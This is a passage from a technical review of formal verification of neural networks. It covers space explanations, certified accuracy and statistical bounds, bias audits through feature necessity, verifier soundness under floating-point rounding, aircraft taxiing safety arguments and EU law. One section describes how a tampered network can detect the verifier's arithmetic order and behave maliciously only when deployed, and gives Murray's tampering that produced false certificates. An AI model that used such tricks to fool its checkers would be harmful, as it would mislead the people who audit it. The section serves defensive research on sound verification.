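which covers 24% of the cube. If it widens x₃ first, the rule becomes

1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4 and 2 ≤ x₃ ≤ 4,

which covers 37.5%. Neither range in either rule can grow any further without breaking the proof. Kolárik and colleagues note that this greedy method tends to give the first features in the order wider ranges and usually doesn't find the largest possible volume.

Ranges also can't express a trade-off between features, such as a high x₃ making up for a low x₁. Kolárik and colleagues therefore allow any formula as an explanation, as long as

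for every x in the input space that satisfies the formula, class(x) = c.

They call this a space explanation. One of their space explanations for the same prediction is x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, which covers half of the cube. The largest rule that doesn't use x₂ is 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16, which covers 73%.

Their tool, SpEXplAIn, gets such formulas from the proof. A solver first proves that "the input is (1, 1, 3)" contradicts "the network predicts another class". A method called Craig interpolation then extracts a formula from the proof that mentions only the input features. The original input satisfies this formula, and the formula still contradicts "the network predicts another class", so it is a correct rule. It usually covers more than the original input, and the tool can apply the method again to widen it further.

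The published examples use small networks. One has 50 hidden neurons and predicts heart attack risk from 13 features, and another has a single hidden layer of 200 neurons and classifies digits. Kolárik and colleagues report that SpEXplAIn handles many input features better than VeriX but many hidden layers worse. The formulas can also be hard to read. A doctor can check a cholesterol range against medical knowledge, but a weighted sum of 13 measurements is much harder to check, so SpEXplAIn also plots the formula for two features at a time.

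### Covering the whole space with rules

A set of rules must cover every input to describe the whole classifier. The rules can overlap, because two correct rules never give the same input different classes. A program can build the set by using a solver to find an input that no rule covers, explaining the prediction for that input, and adding the explanation as a new rule. With yes/no features, repeating these steps eventually covers every input.

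The three explanations of the admitted student cover six of the 16 possible applicants. The contrastive sets from the same prediction show that the classifier rejects five others. The program would have to query the classifier again for the remaining five, who lack three or all four of the features.

Larger models can require a very large number of rules. If every rule fixes at least k yes/no features, covering the space takes at least 2ᵏ rules. A classifier that answers "yes" when a member cast an even number of yes votes would need a separate rule for each of the 65,536 voting records, because changing any vote changes the answer.

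With continuous features, a finite list of ranges may never cover the whole input space. The boundary of the three-feature network is the sloping surface 6x₁ + 5x₃ = 4x₂, and adding more boxes beside it shrinks the gaps but never closes them. A more general formula can close them. The rule "class 1 if 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂, otherwise class 2" covers the entire cube, but it is just the network in a simpler form. Deep networks can have vast numbers of linear pieces, so a complete set of formulas for one might be no easier to understand than its weights.

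Complete coverage doesn't make a classifier robust. The rule "class 1 from 0.6946 upwards, otherwise class 0" describes the one-feature classifier completely, to four decimal places, but the classifier still changes its answer at the threshold.

Rules can support a robustness claim if the system answers only for inputs that lie well inside them. For example, if each feature can change by up to 0.1, every input with x₁ ≥ 1.1 and x₃ ≥ 2.1 stays inside the rule with x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 2, and so keeps class 1. Raising the two limits reduces the rule's coverage from 37.5% to 34.4% of the cube. If the system shrinks all its rules like this and abstains on everything else, any two inputs with different answers are more than 0.2 apart, so it satisfies Leino and colleagues' condition at a radius of 0.2. The list of rules doesn't have to be complete, but the system abstains on any inputs the list misses.

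## What a sample of verified predictions shows

When a verifier checks many randomly drawn inputs, the share it proves locally robust estimates how often the model is robust in use. This rate can be high even though every useful classifier has inputs on its decision boundary, as long as those inputs rarely come up.

### Certified accuracy

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust:

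certified accuracy = (inputs both correct and proved robust) / (all test inputs).

Certified accuracy includes correctness because robustness alone is too easy to achieve. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that always answers "dog". It is perfectly robust because its answer never changes, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because one image in ten shows a dog.

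Timeouts have to count as failures in certified accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test inputs correctly, and the verifier proves 600 of them robust, finds adversarial examples for 50 and runs out of time on 350. Certified accuracy is then 60%. Leaving out the timeouts would raise it to 600 out of 650, or 92%, which would be fair only if the undecided inputs were robust as often as the others. They are probably robust less often, because inputs that are robust by a wide margin are usually quick to prove. The results establish that between 60% and 95% of the 1,000 inputs are robust.

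Two networks with similar accuracy can differ enormously in certified accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a small digit network in the ordinary way, then trained another with attacked images mixed into the training data. For each network, they checked how many of 300 correctly classified images were locally robust at a radius of 5%. They repeated this with test images altered by an attack on a third network. Multiplying the robust share by the accuracy gives a rough certified accuracy:

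| Training and test images | Accuracy | Correct predictions proved robust | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 93.8% | 4% | 3.8% |
| With attacks, original images | 92.9% | 52.3% | 48.6% |
| Ordinary, attacked images | 23.7% | 0% | 0% |
| With attacks, attacked images | 82.7% | 6.7% | 5.5% |

### From a sample to a rate

Suppose a verifier proves local robustness at 950 of 1,000 inputs. The observed share is 95%, but the sample may have been a lucky one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how lucky it can plausibly have been. If the true rate is p and the n inputs are independent, then

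P(observed share ≥ p + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), which is about 0.039 for n = 1,000. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate is therefore 95% − 3.9%, or 91.1%.

The 95% confidence means that if many people each drew 1,000 inputs and calculated a bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound no higher than the true rate. Nobody can tell from the sample alone whether its bound is too high.

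Hoeffding's inequality works for any measurements between 0 and 1, so its bound is looser than necessary when each result is either "proved" or "not proved". An exact binomial calculation gives a lower bound of about 93.7% for the same sample. With either method, halving the margin takes roughly four times as many inputs. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to decide how many inputs to draw from their probabilistic program.

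If none of the n inputs fails, the calculation that Jin and colleagues use for random changes around one input gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. Its 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.3%, compared with 3.9% from Hoeffding's.

Claiming at most one failure in a million therefore requires about three million inputs with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. Each input needs a proof, not just a run of the model, so at 30 seconds per proof, three million inputs would take almost three years on one machine. A GloRo Net could certify that many images in about two minutes at the speed Leino and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, but somebody would still have to collect three million independent images, and certification would have to succeed on all of them.

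### When the bound no longer applies

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 inputs are frames from ten videos, 100 from each. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if one is robust, the next probably is too. The safe approach is to treat the share of robust frames in each video as one measurement. With n = 10, the margin grows from 3.9 to 38.7 percentage points, and the lower bound falls from 91.1% to 56.3%.

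The radius also has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Someone who tries ten radii and reports only the best result is more likely to report a bound that is wrong. They can instead report all ten and allow each bound a 0.5% chance of being wrong rather than 5%, which keeps the total chance of any error to at most 5%. For 950 successes out of 1,000, this lowers the bound only to 89.9%. The network must be fixed in advance too, so the sample can't include inputs that the developers used to train it or to choose it over other networks.

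The hardest assumption to meet is that the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs the model will see in deployment. Suppose a test sample is 90% daytime photographs, 99% of which are robust, and 10% night photographs, 59% of which are robust. The overall rate is 95%. If the deployed camera takes half its photographs at night, the rate falls to 79%, well below the 91.1% bound. Each proof is still valid, but the bound applies only to the original mix of day and night photographs.

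VeriX+ reports a large drop of this kind. For the network trained with attacks, 52.3% of 300 correct predictions were robust, which gives a Hoeffding lower bound of about 45%, assuming the 300 were a random sample. With the same network and radius, only 6.7% of the correct predictions on attacked images were robust.

Even without an attacker, test sets often differ from the inputs a model receives in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, point out that developers usually collect similar numbers of examples from each class because they want the model to work on all of them. A test set of traffic signs built this way contains far too many rare signs to represent an ordinary road. Ordinary accuracy also depends on the assumption that the test set matches use, although people seldom state it.

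If at least 90% of deployed inputs follow the tested distribution, the rate is still at least 0.9 × 91.1%, or about 82%, even if nothing is known about the rest. No bound of this kind helps against an attacker who can choose the starting input, because they can search for one that fails.

Izza and Marques-Silva reject robustness certification in general, but they accept that sampling-based methods can give probabilistic guarantees. They add that the user then has to trust both the inferred distribution and the sampling. This seems right, and a report can make both easier to trust by stating where the inputs came from and what period they cover.

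### Weighting regions by expected use

If the test data don't match use, one remedy is to give each part of the input space the weight it has in use. Dong and colleagues extend a method by Zhao and colleagues that does this. They divide the input space into m small regions and estimate the probability λ that the next input is misclassified:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in region i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that region. "Op" stands for operational profile, a software engineering term for the deployment distribution. If three regions receive 70%, 25% and 5% of the inputs and have error rates of 0%, 2% and 40%, then λ is 2.5%. A plain average of the three error rates would be 14%, because it gives the third region as much weight as the first.

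Finding λᵢ requires the correct label for the whole region. Dong and colleagues therefore make each region smaller than the gap Yang and colleagues measured between classes, and assume that every input in it has the same correct label. They estimate the weights by smoothing the collected data, and the error rates by running the model on random inputs from each region.

Proofs can replace some of this sampling. If a verifier proves that the model gives the correct class throughout region i, λᵢ is 0. If the proof covers only part of the region and inputs are spread evenly over the whole region, λᵢ is at most the share left uncovered. (Dong and colleagues write that λᵢ can be set to the covered share, which appears to be a mistake.) With many features, a partial proof lowers the bound on λᵢ very little. For an image with 784 pixels, a proof that reaches 99% of the way to the region's edge for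 every pixel covers 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.04%, of the region's volume.

Most regions contain no collected data, so nobody knows their correct labels. Dong and colleagues run the model on random inputs from each such region and treat its most common label as correct. If the model gives every input in a region the same wrong label, this method counts all of those predictions as correct.

This may explain why their estimates are so low. In the main example, which has two features and 62,500 regions, the estimated λ is 0.49%, but the model misclassified 1.80% of the test points. On a second, sparser artificial dataset, the estimate is 0.83% and the test error is 8.00%. The method assumes that the data follow the deployment distribution. If the test points do, each estimate should roughly match the corresponding test error.

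The published upper bounds don't reach the test error. For the main example, the 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. These numbers fit the formula only if the figures labelled as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.9%, which is still only half the test error.

Images have too many regions to check them all, so Dong and colleagues sample regions around known images. They first compress each image to a short list of numbers, then use the compressed versions to estimate how common such images are. Testing one region took 0.43 seconds for digits and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10. Weighting robustness by use is sound, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the labels and the weights, which a verifier can't check.

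### How much of a region is unsafe

Certified accuracy doesn't distinguish between an input with one adversarial example in its region and an input whose prediction changes almost everywhere in its region. Some methods instead estimate what share of the region is unsafe. In the thesis *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari (2026) studies this as a counting problem, #DNN-Verification, and covers exact counting, an approximate method called CountingProVe, and ways to list the safe parts of a region with probabilistic guarantees.

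The one-feature classifier that changes class at 0.6946 shows how splitting a region can bound its unsafe share. For the input 0.7 and a radius of 0.1, the region runs from 0.6 to 0.8. A program halves this region and proves that the upper half is safe. It then halves the lower half and proves that everything from 0.6 to 0.65 gets the wrong class, so between 25% and 50% of the region is unsafe. One more split narrows this to between 37.5% and 50%, and the true share is about 47%.

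Sampling takes less computation but works poorly when failures are rare. Li and colleagues use two shortcuts. The first measures the predicted class's lead over its rivals across random changes to the input. If the lead averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1 and follows a normal distribution, it falls below zero for about three changes in 100,000, so a program can estimate the failure rate even if no sample fails. But the estimate depends on the distribution's shape far from the average, where there may be no samples to check it.

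Their second shortcut, adaptive multilevel splitting, does search there. The program keeps the changes that come closest to breaking the prediction, generates new ones near them, and repeats. If it keeps the closest tenth at each stage and reaches failures after six stages, the failure rate is about one in a million. This takes thousands of samples instead of millions. It is still too slow to run on every input, so Li and colleagues run it on some inputs and use the results to correct the first method's estimates. Dong and colleagues also use it for their image regions.

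An unsafe share is useful for comparing inputs or judging the risk from accidental noise. An attacker could still find the unsafe part even if it is tiny, as with the probabilistic guarantees for single predictions.

### Explanation size as a warning sign

In a sample of minimal explanations, the share that are empty is the robustness rate. The length of the non-empty explanations may also be informative. Wu and colleagues found that wrong predictions tend to have longer explanations than correct ones. The table gives the average explanation length in pixels for the two digit networks above, excluding images where the network was locally robust.

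| Training and test images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 177 | 399 |
| With attacks, original images | 128 | 311 |
| Ordinary, attacked images | 466 | 562 |
| With attacks, attacked images | 299 | 536 |

A likely reason is that when a prediction is wrong, the predicted class often scores only slightly higher than the next one, so the program can free only a few pixels before the class might change. The network's confidence also tends to be low in such cases, so explanation size may not add any information beyond confidence.

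To test this, Wu and colleagues collected 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions for digits, and the same for traffic signs. They describe explanation size as competitive on both datasets with a baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, which flags predictions whose highest softmax percentage is low. They then combined the two measures in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a prediction as right or wrong based on the most similar predictions in its training data. After training on 700 predictions, it labelled 82% of the remaining 300 correctly for digits and 73% for traffic signs. Other kinds of classifier did about as well.

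The result is clearly better than the 50% that random guessing would score on these balanced samples, but the combined score doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from explanation size. Wrong predictions are also much rarer in use than in this test. Suppose a network makes 60 errors in 1,000 predictions, and the detector correctly classifies 82% of both the errors and the correct predictions. It would flag about 49 errors and 169 correct predictions, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be justified.

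Explanation size did better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues gave a convolutional digit network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, after converting the colour images to greyscale and cropping them to the right size. They scored each measure by its AUROC. For explanation size, this is the chance that a random unfamiliar image has a longer explanation than a random digit. Random guessing would score 50%. Explanation size scored 93% for the photographs and 98% for the traffic signs, and confidence scored lower on both.

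However, these images are easy to tell apart because a handwritten digit is mostly black background and a photograph usually isn't. Counting the dark pixels might work nearly as well. A harder, more useful test would be handwritten letters, or digits from a different scanner.

Explanation size is correlated with error, but the proof does not guarantee that a prediction is correct, whether its explanation is long or short. Of 300 wrong predictions on original images by the network trained with attacks, 2% were locally robust, so they had empty explanations, the shortest possible. The ordinary network's correct predictions on attacked images had longer explanations on average than its wrong predictions on original images. A threshold that catches errors on original images would also flag many of those correct predictions.

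Any threshold also applies to only one radius, feature order and time limit, since all three affect the explanation's length. With a fixed time limit, a slower computer can make every image look more suspicious. Explanations also require extra computation, whereas the model produces a confidence score with each prediction.

### Looking for reliance on a feature

Explanations seem better suited to checking whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's gender. If the verified explanation for a rejected loan contains only income and debt, the model may still rely on gender, because another minimal explanation for the same prediction may contain it. An auditor therefore has to check whether any minimal explanation includes gender.

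Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, show how to check whether a feature is necessary, meaning that it occurs in every explanation of a prediction, without listing all the explanations. The check takes one query, because changing a necessary feature alone can flip the prediction. For a yes/no feature, the program only has to run the model once with the value flipped.

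Checking whether a feature occurs in at least one minimal explanation is harder. It does if some set of features is sufficient with it but not without it. Every minimal explanation inside that set must then contain the feature. If one didn't, the set would still be sufficient without the feature, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient.

Huang and colleagues search for such a set as follows:

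1. Pick a set that contains the feature and that earlier steps haven't ruled out.
2. If the set isn't sufficient, rule out the set and all its subsets.
3. If it is sufficient even without the feature, rule out the set and every larger set that contains it.
4. If it is sufficient only with the feature, stop. The feature occurs in some minimal explanation.

If no sets are left, the feature occurs in none.

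Suppose a classifier with four yes/no features answers 1 when at least two of the first three are 1. For an input where all four are 1, the minimal explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. To test whether feature 1 occurs in a minimal explanation, the program might try {1}, which isn't sufficient, and then {1, 2}, which is sufficient but wouldn't be without feature 1. To test feature 4, it has to rule out all eight sets that contain it. {4}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} aren't sufficient, while {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4} remain sufficient without feature 4. The full set therefore doesn't need feature 4 either, so feature 4 occurs in no minimal explanation.

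Huang and colleagues developed this search for monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, the program runs such a model only twice, with all the free features at their lowest values and then at their highest. For an ordinary neural network, each check requires a full verifier query, and there may be exponentially many sets to check. Huang and colleagues place the problem for neural networks in Σ₂ᵖ, the complexity class that also contains the search for a smallest explanation. If a query times out, it doesn't show whether the feature is involved.

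Their definitions put no limit on how far features can change, but the argument also works inside a perturbation region. Because of the duality Huang and Marques-Silva proved, a program can look for the feature in minimal contrastive sets instead.

A program that can list all the minimal explanations can also calculate the share of them that include a given feature. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes this share as formal feature attribution. In the four-feature example, it is two-thirds for each of the first three features and zero for the fourth. A zero shows that a feature appears in no minimal explanation only if the list is complete, and approximate versions use only part of the list.

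If a feature is in a minimal explanation and no constraints exclude any inputs, the model's answer depends on that feature. When the feature and those outside the explanation are allowed to vary, some input gets a different class. Restoring only this feature to its original value brings the original class back. If that feature is gender, an auditor can therefore show two inputs that differ only in gender and get different decisions, although the rest of the application may look unrealistic.

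A model can use a feature that occurs in none of a prediction's minimal explanations. Another of Huang and colleagues' classifiers answers 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, if features 1 and 4 are both 1, or if features 3 and 4 are both 1. For the input (0, 1, 0, 0), it answers 0, and the minimal explanations are {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Feature 2 occurs in neither, yet the model uses it, because (1, 1, 0, 0) gets class 1 and (1, 0, 0, 0) gets class 0. Fixing feature 2 at 1 never helps to guarantee a 0, because that value can only push the answer towards 1. In the same way, an applicant's gender could be missing from every explanation of a loan approval if it counted against the applicant.

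A small radius can also hide a feature. If gender is coded as 0 or 1 and the l∞ radius is 0.05, gender can't change, so it never occurs in a minimal explanation. The region has to include every value the suspect feature can actually take. If the model is locally robust, the only minimal explanation is empty, so every feature passes the test.

To show that the whole model never bases a decision on gender alone, an auditor needs a proof that no two inputs that differ only in gender get different classes. Like the properties in the previous section, this one compares two runs of the network, and it may be too hard to prove for a large network. Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. The auditor draws 3,000 real applications at random, flips the gender in each and runs the model again. If no decision changes, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that flipping gender alone would change the decision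 for at most one application in 1,000, as long as future applications come from the same distribution.

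## From robustness results to a safety argument

Suppose a verifier proves that a network in a car keeps the answer "stop sign" under every small change to one photograph. To conclude from this that the car is safe, someone also has to show the following:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The proof holds for the program that runs in the car | A verifier that accounts for rounding, and a proof that a second program can check |
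| The answer is correct | Labelled test images from the roads where the car will drive |
| The perturbation region contains the changes that occur | Measurements of the camera and the weather, and a description of possible attacks |
| The car copes with the errors that remain | Analysis and tests of the whole system, including brakes, other sensors and the driver |

The word "safe" makes it easy to skip these steps. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) informally call a network's decision safe if it satisfies a given property that a verifier can prove or refute. Their definition of local robustness requires the correct label across the whole region, so it covers the second claim too. But a person has to supply that label, and nobody can do so for a sign the car encounters for the first time. They also assume that safety assurance needs regulated processes and someone accountable.

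### Rounding in the verifier and in the car

Most verifiers prove a statement about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation.

The verifier's own calculations are also subject to rounding. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in a solver that some verifiers use, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard constructed adversarial images that exploit rounding. By also altering the network's weights or structure, they got wrong results from CROWN, a verifier that computes bounds without splitting.

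Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed program still rounds. Even the order in which it adds numbers can matter. In double precision, a common format, the number 2⁵³ + 1 doesn't exist, and the computer may round it to 2⁵³. Therefore

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

An attacker can build into a network a sum that comes out as 1 or 0 depending on the order of addition, and make the network behave normally at 1 and swap its classes at 0. A verifier that adds in the order that gives 1 finds no rounding error and approves the network, but a computer that adds in the order that gives 0 runs the malicious version. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Some hardware changes the order from one run to the next, and they knew of no verifier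 that is sound under those conditions.

The danger seems much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) attacked the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which calculates in exact fractions. He found falsely certified inputs for all three of its original networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 for digits, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

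Murray then tampered with the digit network by adding a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in the deployed format the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, he found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same tampering on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

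His remedy is to demand a larger lead. The original certifier accepts an input if the predicted class leads each rival by more than Lε, where L limits how fast that lead can change. The new one requires, in outline,

lead > Lε + D,

where D bounds the effect of rounding at the original input and at every input within ε. It takes milliseconds per input and costs few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measurements of the network before deployment recover most of the loss. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is a separate Python program that nobody has verified.

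Rounding may be a bigger problem for verified explanations than for these certificates. A certifier based on Lipschitz constants underestimates robustness, so most inputs pass by a wide margin. But the deletion algorithm frees as many features as it can, so its last successful proof may succeed by a tiny margin. A simple precaution is to require the lead in every query to exceed a small positive threshold instead of zero. The threshold has to be larger than the rounding error, and it may add a few features to the explanation.

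Anyone who trained the network and explains its predictions for their own use can probably stop there, but an auditor who receives the weights from the company under audit should go further, because the company could have planted the error.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier is also a large program that may contain ordinary bugs. One way to avoid relying on it is to have it write down its proof, so that a much simpler program can check each step. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, counts a method as formal only if it produces something that a second, independent tool could check, so a verifier that prints only the word "robust" doesn't qualify.

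For a verifier that splits on ReLUs, the proof, or certificate, can list the splits and give a short calculation for each final case. Suppose that in one case two neurons satisfy a ≥ 0.7 and b ≥ 0.6, and the predicted class's lead is 2a + b − 1.5. The certificate lists the multipliers 2 and 1. The checker multiplies the inequalities by these numbers and adds them to get 2a + b ≥ 2, so the lead is at least 0.5. It also confirms that the cases cover the whole region. Finding the right splits and multipliers may take hours, but a program can check them using only multiplication and addition in exact fractions. The certificate can still be enormous because it needs an entry for every case. A verified explanation needs only one certificate, for the query that fixes exactly the listed features.

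The certificate proves only the formula given to the verifier. Kekatos and colleagues warn that when a program translates sentences into logic, a mistranslation can lead to a flawless proof of the wrong statement. The same can happen here if the formula describes the network in exact arithmetic, or omits the step that shrinks the camera image before the network receives it.

### Does the explanation show that taxiing is safe?

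The VeriX developers tried their tool on a network that helps an aircraft taxi. A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway, and a program crops the picture and shrinks it to 27 by 54 greyscale pixels. The network uses this image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline so that a controller can correct its position.

Wu shows explanations for six pictures at a radius of 5%. The explanations include the centreline and a more distant line, and some also include the dark area at the bottom of the picture, where the centreline could have been. Wu concludes that the estimate will stay within an acceptable discrepancy after modest changes, such as different brightness due to the weather, and that "taxiing will not be compromised".

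As noted earlier, this doesn't follow, because weather also changes the pixels that the proof holds fixed. A picture with three pixels is enough to show that the explanation can't settle the matter in either direction. Let each pixel change by up to 0.05, allow the estimate to move by 0.5 metres, and compare two networks:

estimate A = 20x₁ + 20x₂ and estimate B = 20x₁ − 20x₂.

In both networks, changing x₁ or x₂ alone by 0.05 moves the estimate by a metre, and x₃ has no effect, so both have the same minimal explanation, {x₁, x₂}. If the whole picture gets brighter by 0.05, estimate A moves by 2 metres and estimate B doesn't move.

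The aircraft's explanations aren't empty, so if they are minimal, then for each estimate, some change of at most 5% moves it beyond the limit. That change may be an odd pattern of noise that no weather would produce.

The right query fixes no pixels and lets one number t vary:

for every t with |t| ≤ 0.05, |estimate(x + t) − estimate(x)| ≤ δ,

where x + t means that t is added to every pixel, and δ is the acceptable discrepancy in metres. This should be far easier than the queries VeriX already makes, since the region is a line. Along a line, the output of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so a verifier can follow it from one end to the other and check the points where the slope changes. Pixels can't become brighter than white, but 1 − ReLU(1 − x − t) applies that limit with the same building blocks the network uses.

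Adding the same number everywhere is a crude model of weather. A cloud dims bright areas more than dark ones, which is closer to multiplying every pixel by the same factor. A better query would use the pictures

(1 + s)x + t + noise,

with separate limits for s, for t and for the noise in each pixel, all taken from photographs of the same taxiway in different conditions. Shadows, drops on the lens and snow on the centreline would still lie outside the region. And even the better query covers only one picture, while a taxiing aircraft takes a new one every moment.

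### Errors that steer an aircraft

The acceptable discrepancy δ should depend on what the aircraft can tolerate. In the six pictures, the network's estimates are off by 2 to 20 centimetres. If the steering works with errors of up to 50 centimetres, and the network's largest error in normal light is 20, then 30 centimetres remain for additional error caused by the weather. Six pictures can't establish the 20-centimetre limit, so this part of the argument needs a large test set.

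Finding out what the steering tolerates takes closed-loop verification, which studies the camera, network, controller and aircraft together over time. A very simple model shows the idea. Let p be the aircraft's distance from the centreline and e the error in the estimate, and suppose that at every step the controller steers back by half the estimated distance:

new p = p − ½(p + e) = ½p − ½e.

If the error never exceeds 0.5 metres, an aircraft that starts 2 metres off is at most 1.25 metres off after one step and 0.875 after two. It keeps getting closer until it is about 0.5 metres from the line, and no sequence of errors within the limit can push it back out to 2 metres. This result covers the aircraft's whole path, which proofs about single pictures don't do, however many there are.

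The model also shows problems that don't appear in single pictures. If changed light makes every estimate 0.5 metres too high, the aircraft settles 0.5 metres to one side, because the errors don't cancel out. If the controller overcorrects, steering back by 2.5 times the distance, the aircraft swings further out at every step, even when every estimate is perfect.

It can also justify accepting a network that fails some local checks. If the controller never moves the aircraft by more than 0.3 metres at a time, one wildly wrong estimate does limited damage, and the next correct estimates let the controller undo it. Safety then depends on how many errors come in a row. At ten pictures a second, a network that is wrong once in 1,000 pictures makes about 36 errors an hour. These would be harmless if they were spread out, but consecutive pictures look alike, so the errors are likely to come in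 runs.

A real aircraft also has a heading, a speed and a delay before it responds, so the full model is much larger. The hardest part is probably modelling how the aircraft's position affects the picture its camera takes. An image generator like the one Fijalkow and Gupta used for digits could do this. The proof would then hold for generated pictures, and somebody would have to show that they resemble real ones closely enough.

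### Asking about one dangerous class

Local robustness treats every change of class as equally bad. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that verifiers should use their limited time on the most harmful errors. In their example, the class closest to "stop" is "no passing", which they rate as low risk, while the dangerous one is "60 km/h". Their tool, ViTaX, checks for changes to a single class that the user picks.

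ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the score of the dangerous class t, with the most sensitive first. It then looks for the longest set A from the top of this ranking for which a verifier can prove that

for every x′ in R that differs from x only in A, score(original class) > score(t).

Adding pixels to A only enlarges the region, so the program can use binary search. In an example with 16 pixels, it tests the top 16 and then the top 8, and both fail. The top 4 pass, the top 6 fail, and the top 5 pass, so A contains five pixels. For an image of a digit with 784 pixels, the search takes about ten queries.

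The roles are the reverse of those in a verified explanation. The pixels in A may change and all the others stay fixed, so it is the pixels outside A that form a sufficient set, and only against the class t. The results need to be read with this in mind:

| Images and method | Pixels listed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ViTaX | 121 | 12 s |
| Digits, VeriX | 472 | 700 s |
| Traffic signs, ViTaX | 31 | 47 s |
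| Traffic signs, VeriX | 765 | 1,536 s |

ViTaX's shorter lists, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage, mean weaker proofs, because fewer pixels may change. If the network could never confuse the image with class t, ViTaX would list every pixel. A shorter list means a stronger proof for VeriX, because fewer pixels have to stay fixed. ViTaX's speed is an advantage, though much of it comes from asking an easier question with far fewer queries.

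They also report that ViTaX's pixels have more influence on the dangerous class, t. In a test of how far changing the listed pixels pushes the prediction towards t, ViTaX scored 0.56 for digits and VeriX 0.16. The difference is partly by design, since ViTaX chooses its pixels by their effect on t and VeriX has no target. In another test, they kept the listed pixels and replaced the rest with parts of images from class t. With ViTaX's pixels, the prediction avoided t in 97% of trials for digits but only 70% for signs, compared with 99% and 93% for VeriX. Treating ViTaX's list as a sufficient set would therefore often be wrong for traffic signs.

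ViTaX also used the CP-Star verification method to produce results for networks with up to about 694,000 parameters, in roughly a minute per image. These results may not be proofs. On a small digit network, the sets averaged 129.66 pixels with the exact method and 130.28 with CP-Star. Given the same images and ranking, a sound method cannot approve a larger set than an exact one. CP-Star therefore seems to have approved at least one set that the exact method rejected, unless the exact method ran into time limits or numerical errors. A faster method that is sound but incomplete averaged 111.46 pixels because it could prove less.

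Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof may not extend to other classes, so the image might still be misclassified as a third one. Their own example includes a stop sign read as "no passing". A car that makes this error doesn't stop either, so the error is hardly low risk. Before using a targeted proof, an analyst should list every class that would make the car drive on, and get a proof for each. Basing the list on the harm each error would do is useful because the analyst could then leave out confusions between speed limits that differ by 10 km/h, and save the verifier's time for the errors that matter.

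### What the law asks for

European law requires evidence of robustness and explanations, but it doesn't require a proof for either. Developers of high-risk systems will have to show that their systems meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act before selling them. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It doesn't set a radius, a distance or a minimum certified accuracy. A developer could offer certified accuracy as evidence, but would have to justify the perturbation region separately. Aircraft are largely exempt from these rules and fall under aviation law, which has to take the Act's requirements into account.

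Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system, including credit decisions. The explanation has to describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a rejected loan, "income and debt" might serve as the main elements, and a proof would make that statement more reliable. The applicant still wouldn't learn from the proof what to change, or whether a loan officer could have overruled the model, which is part of the system's role.

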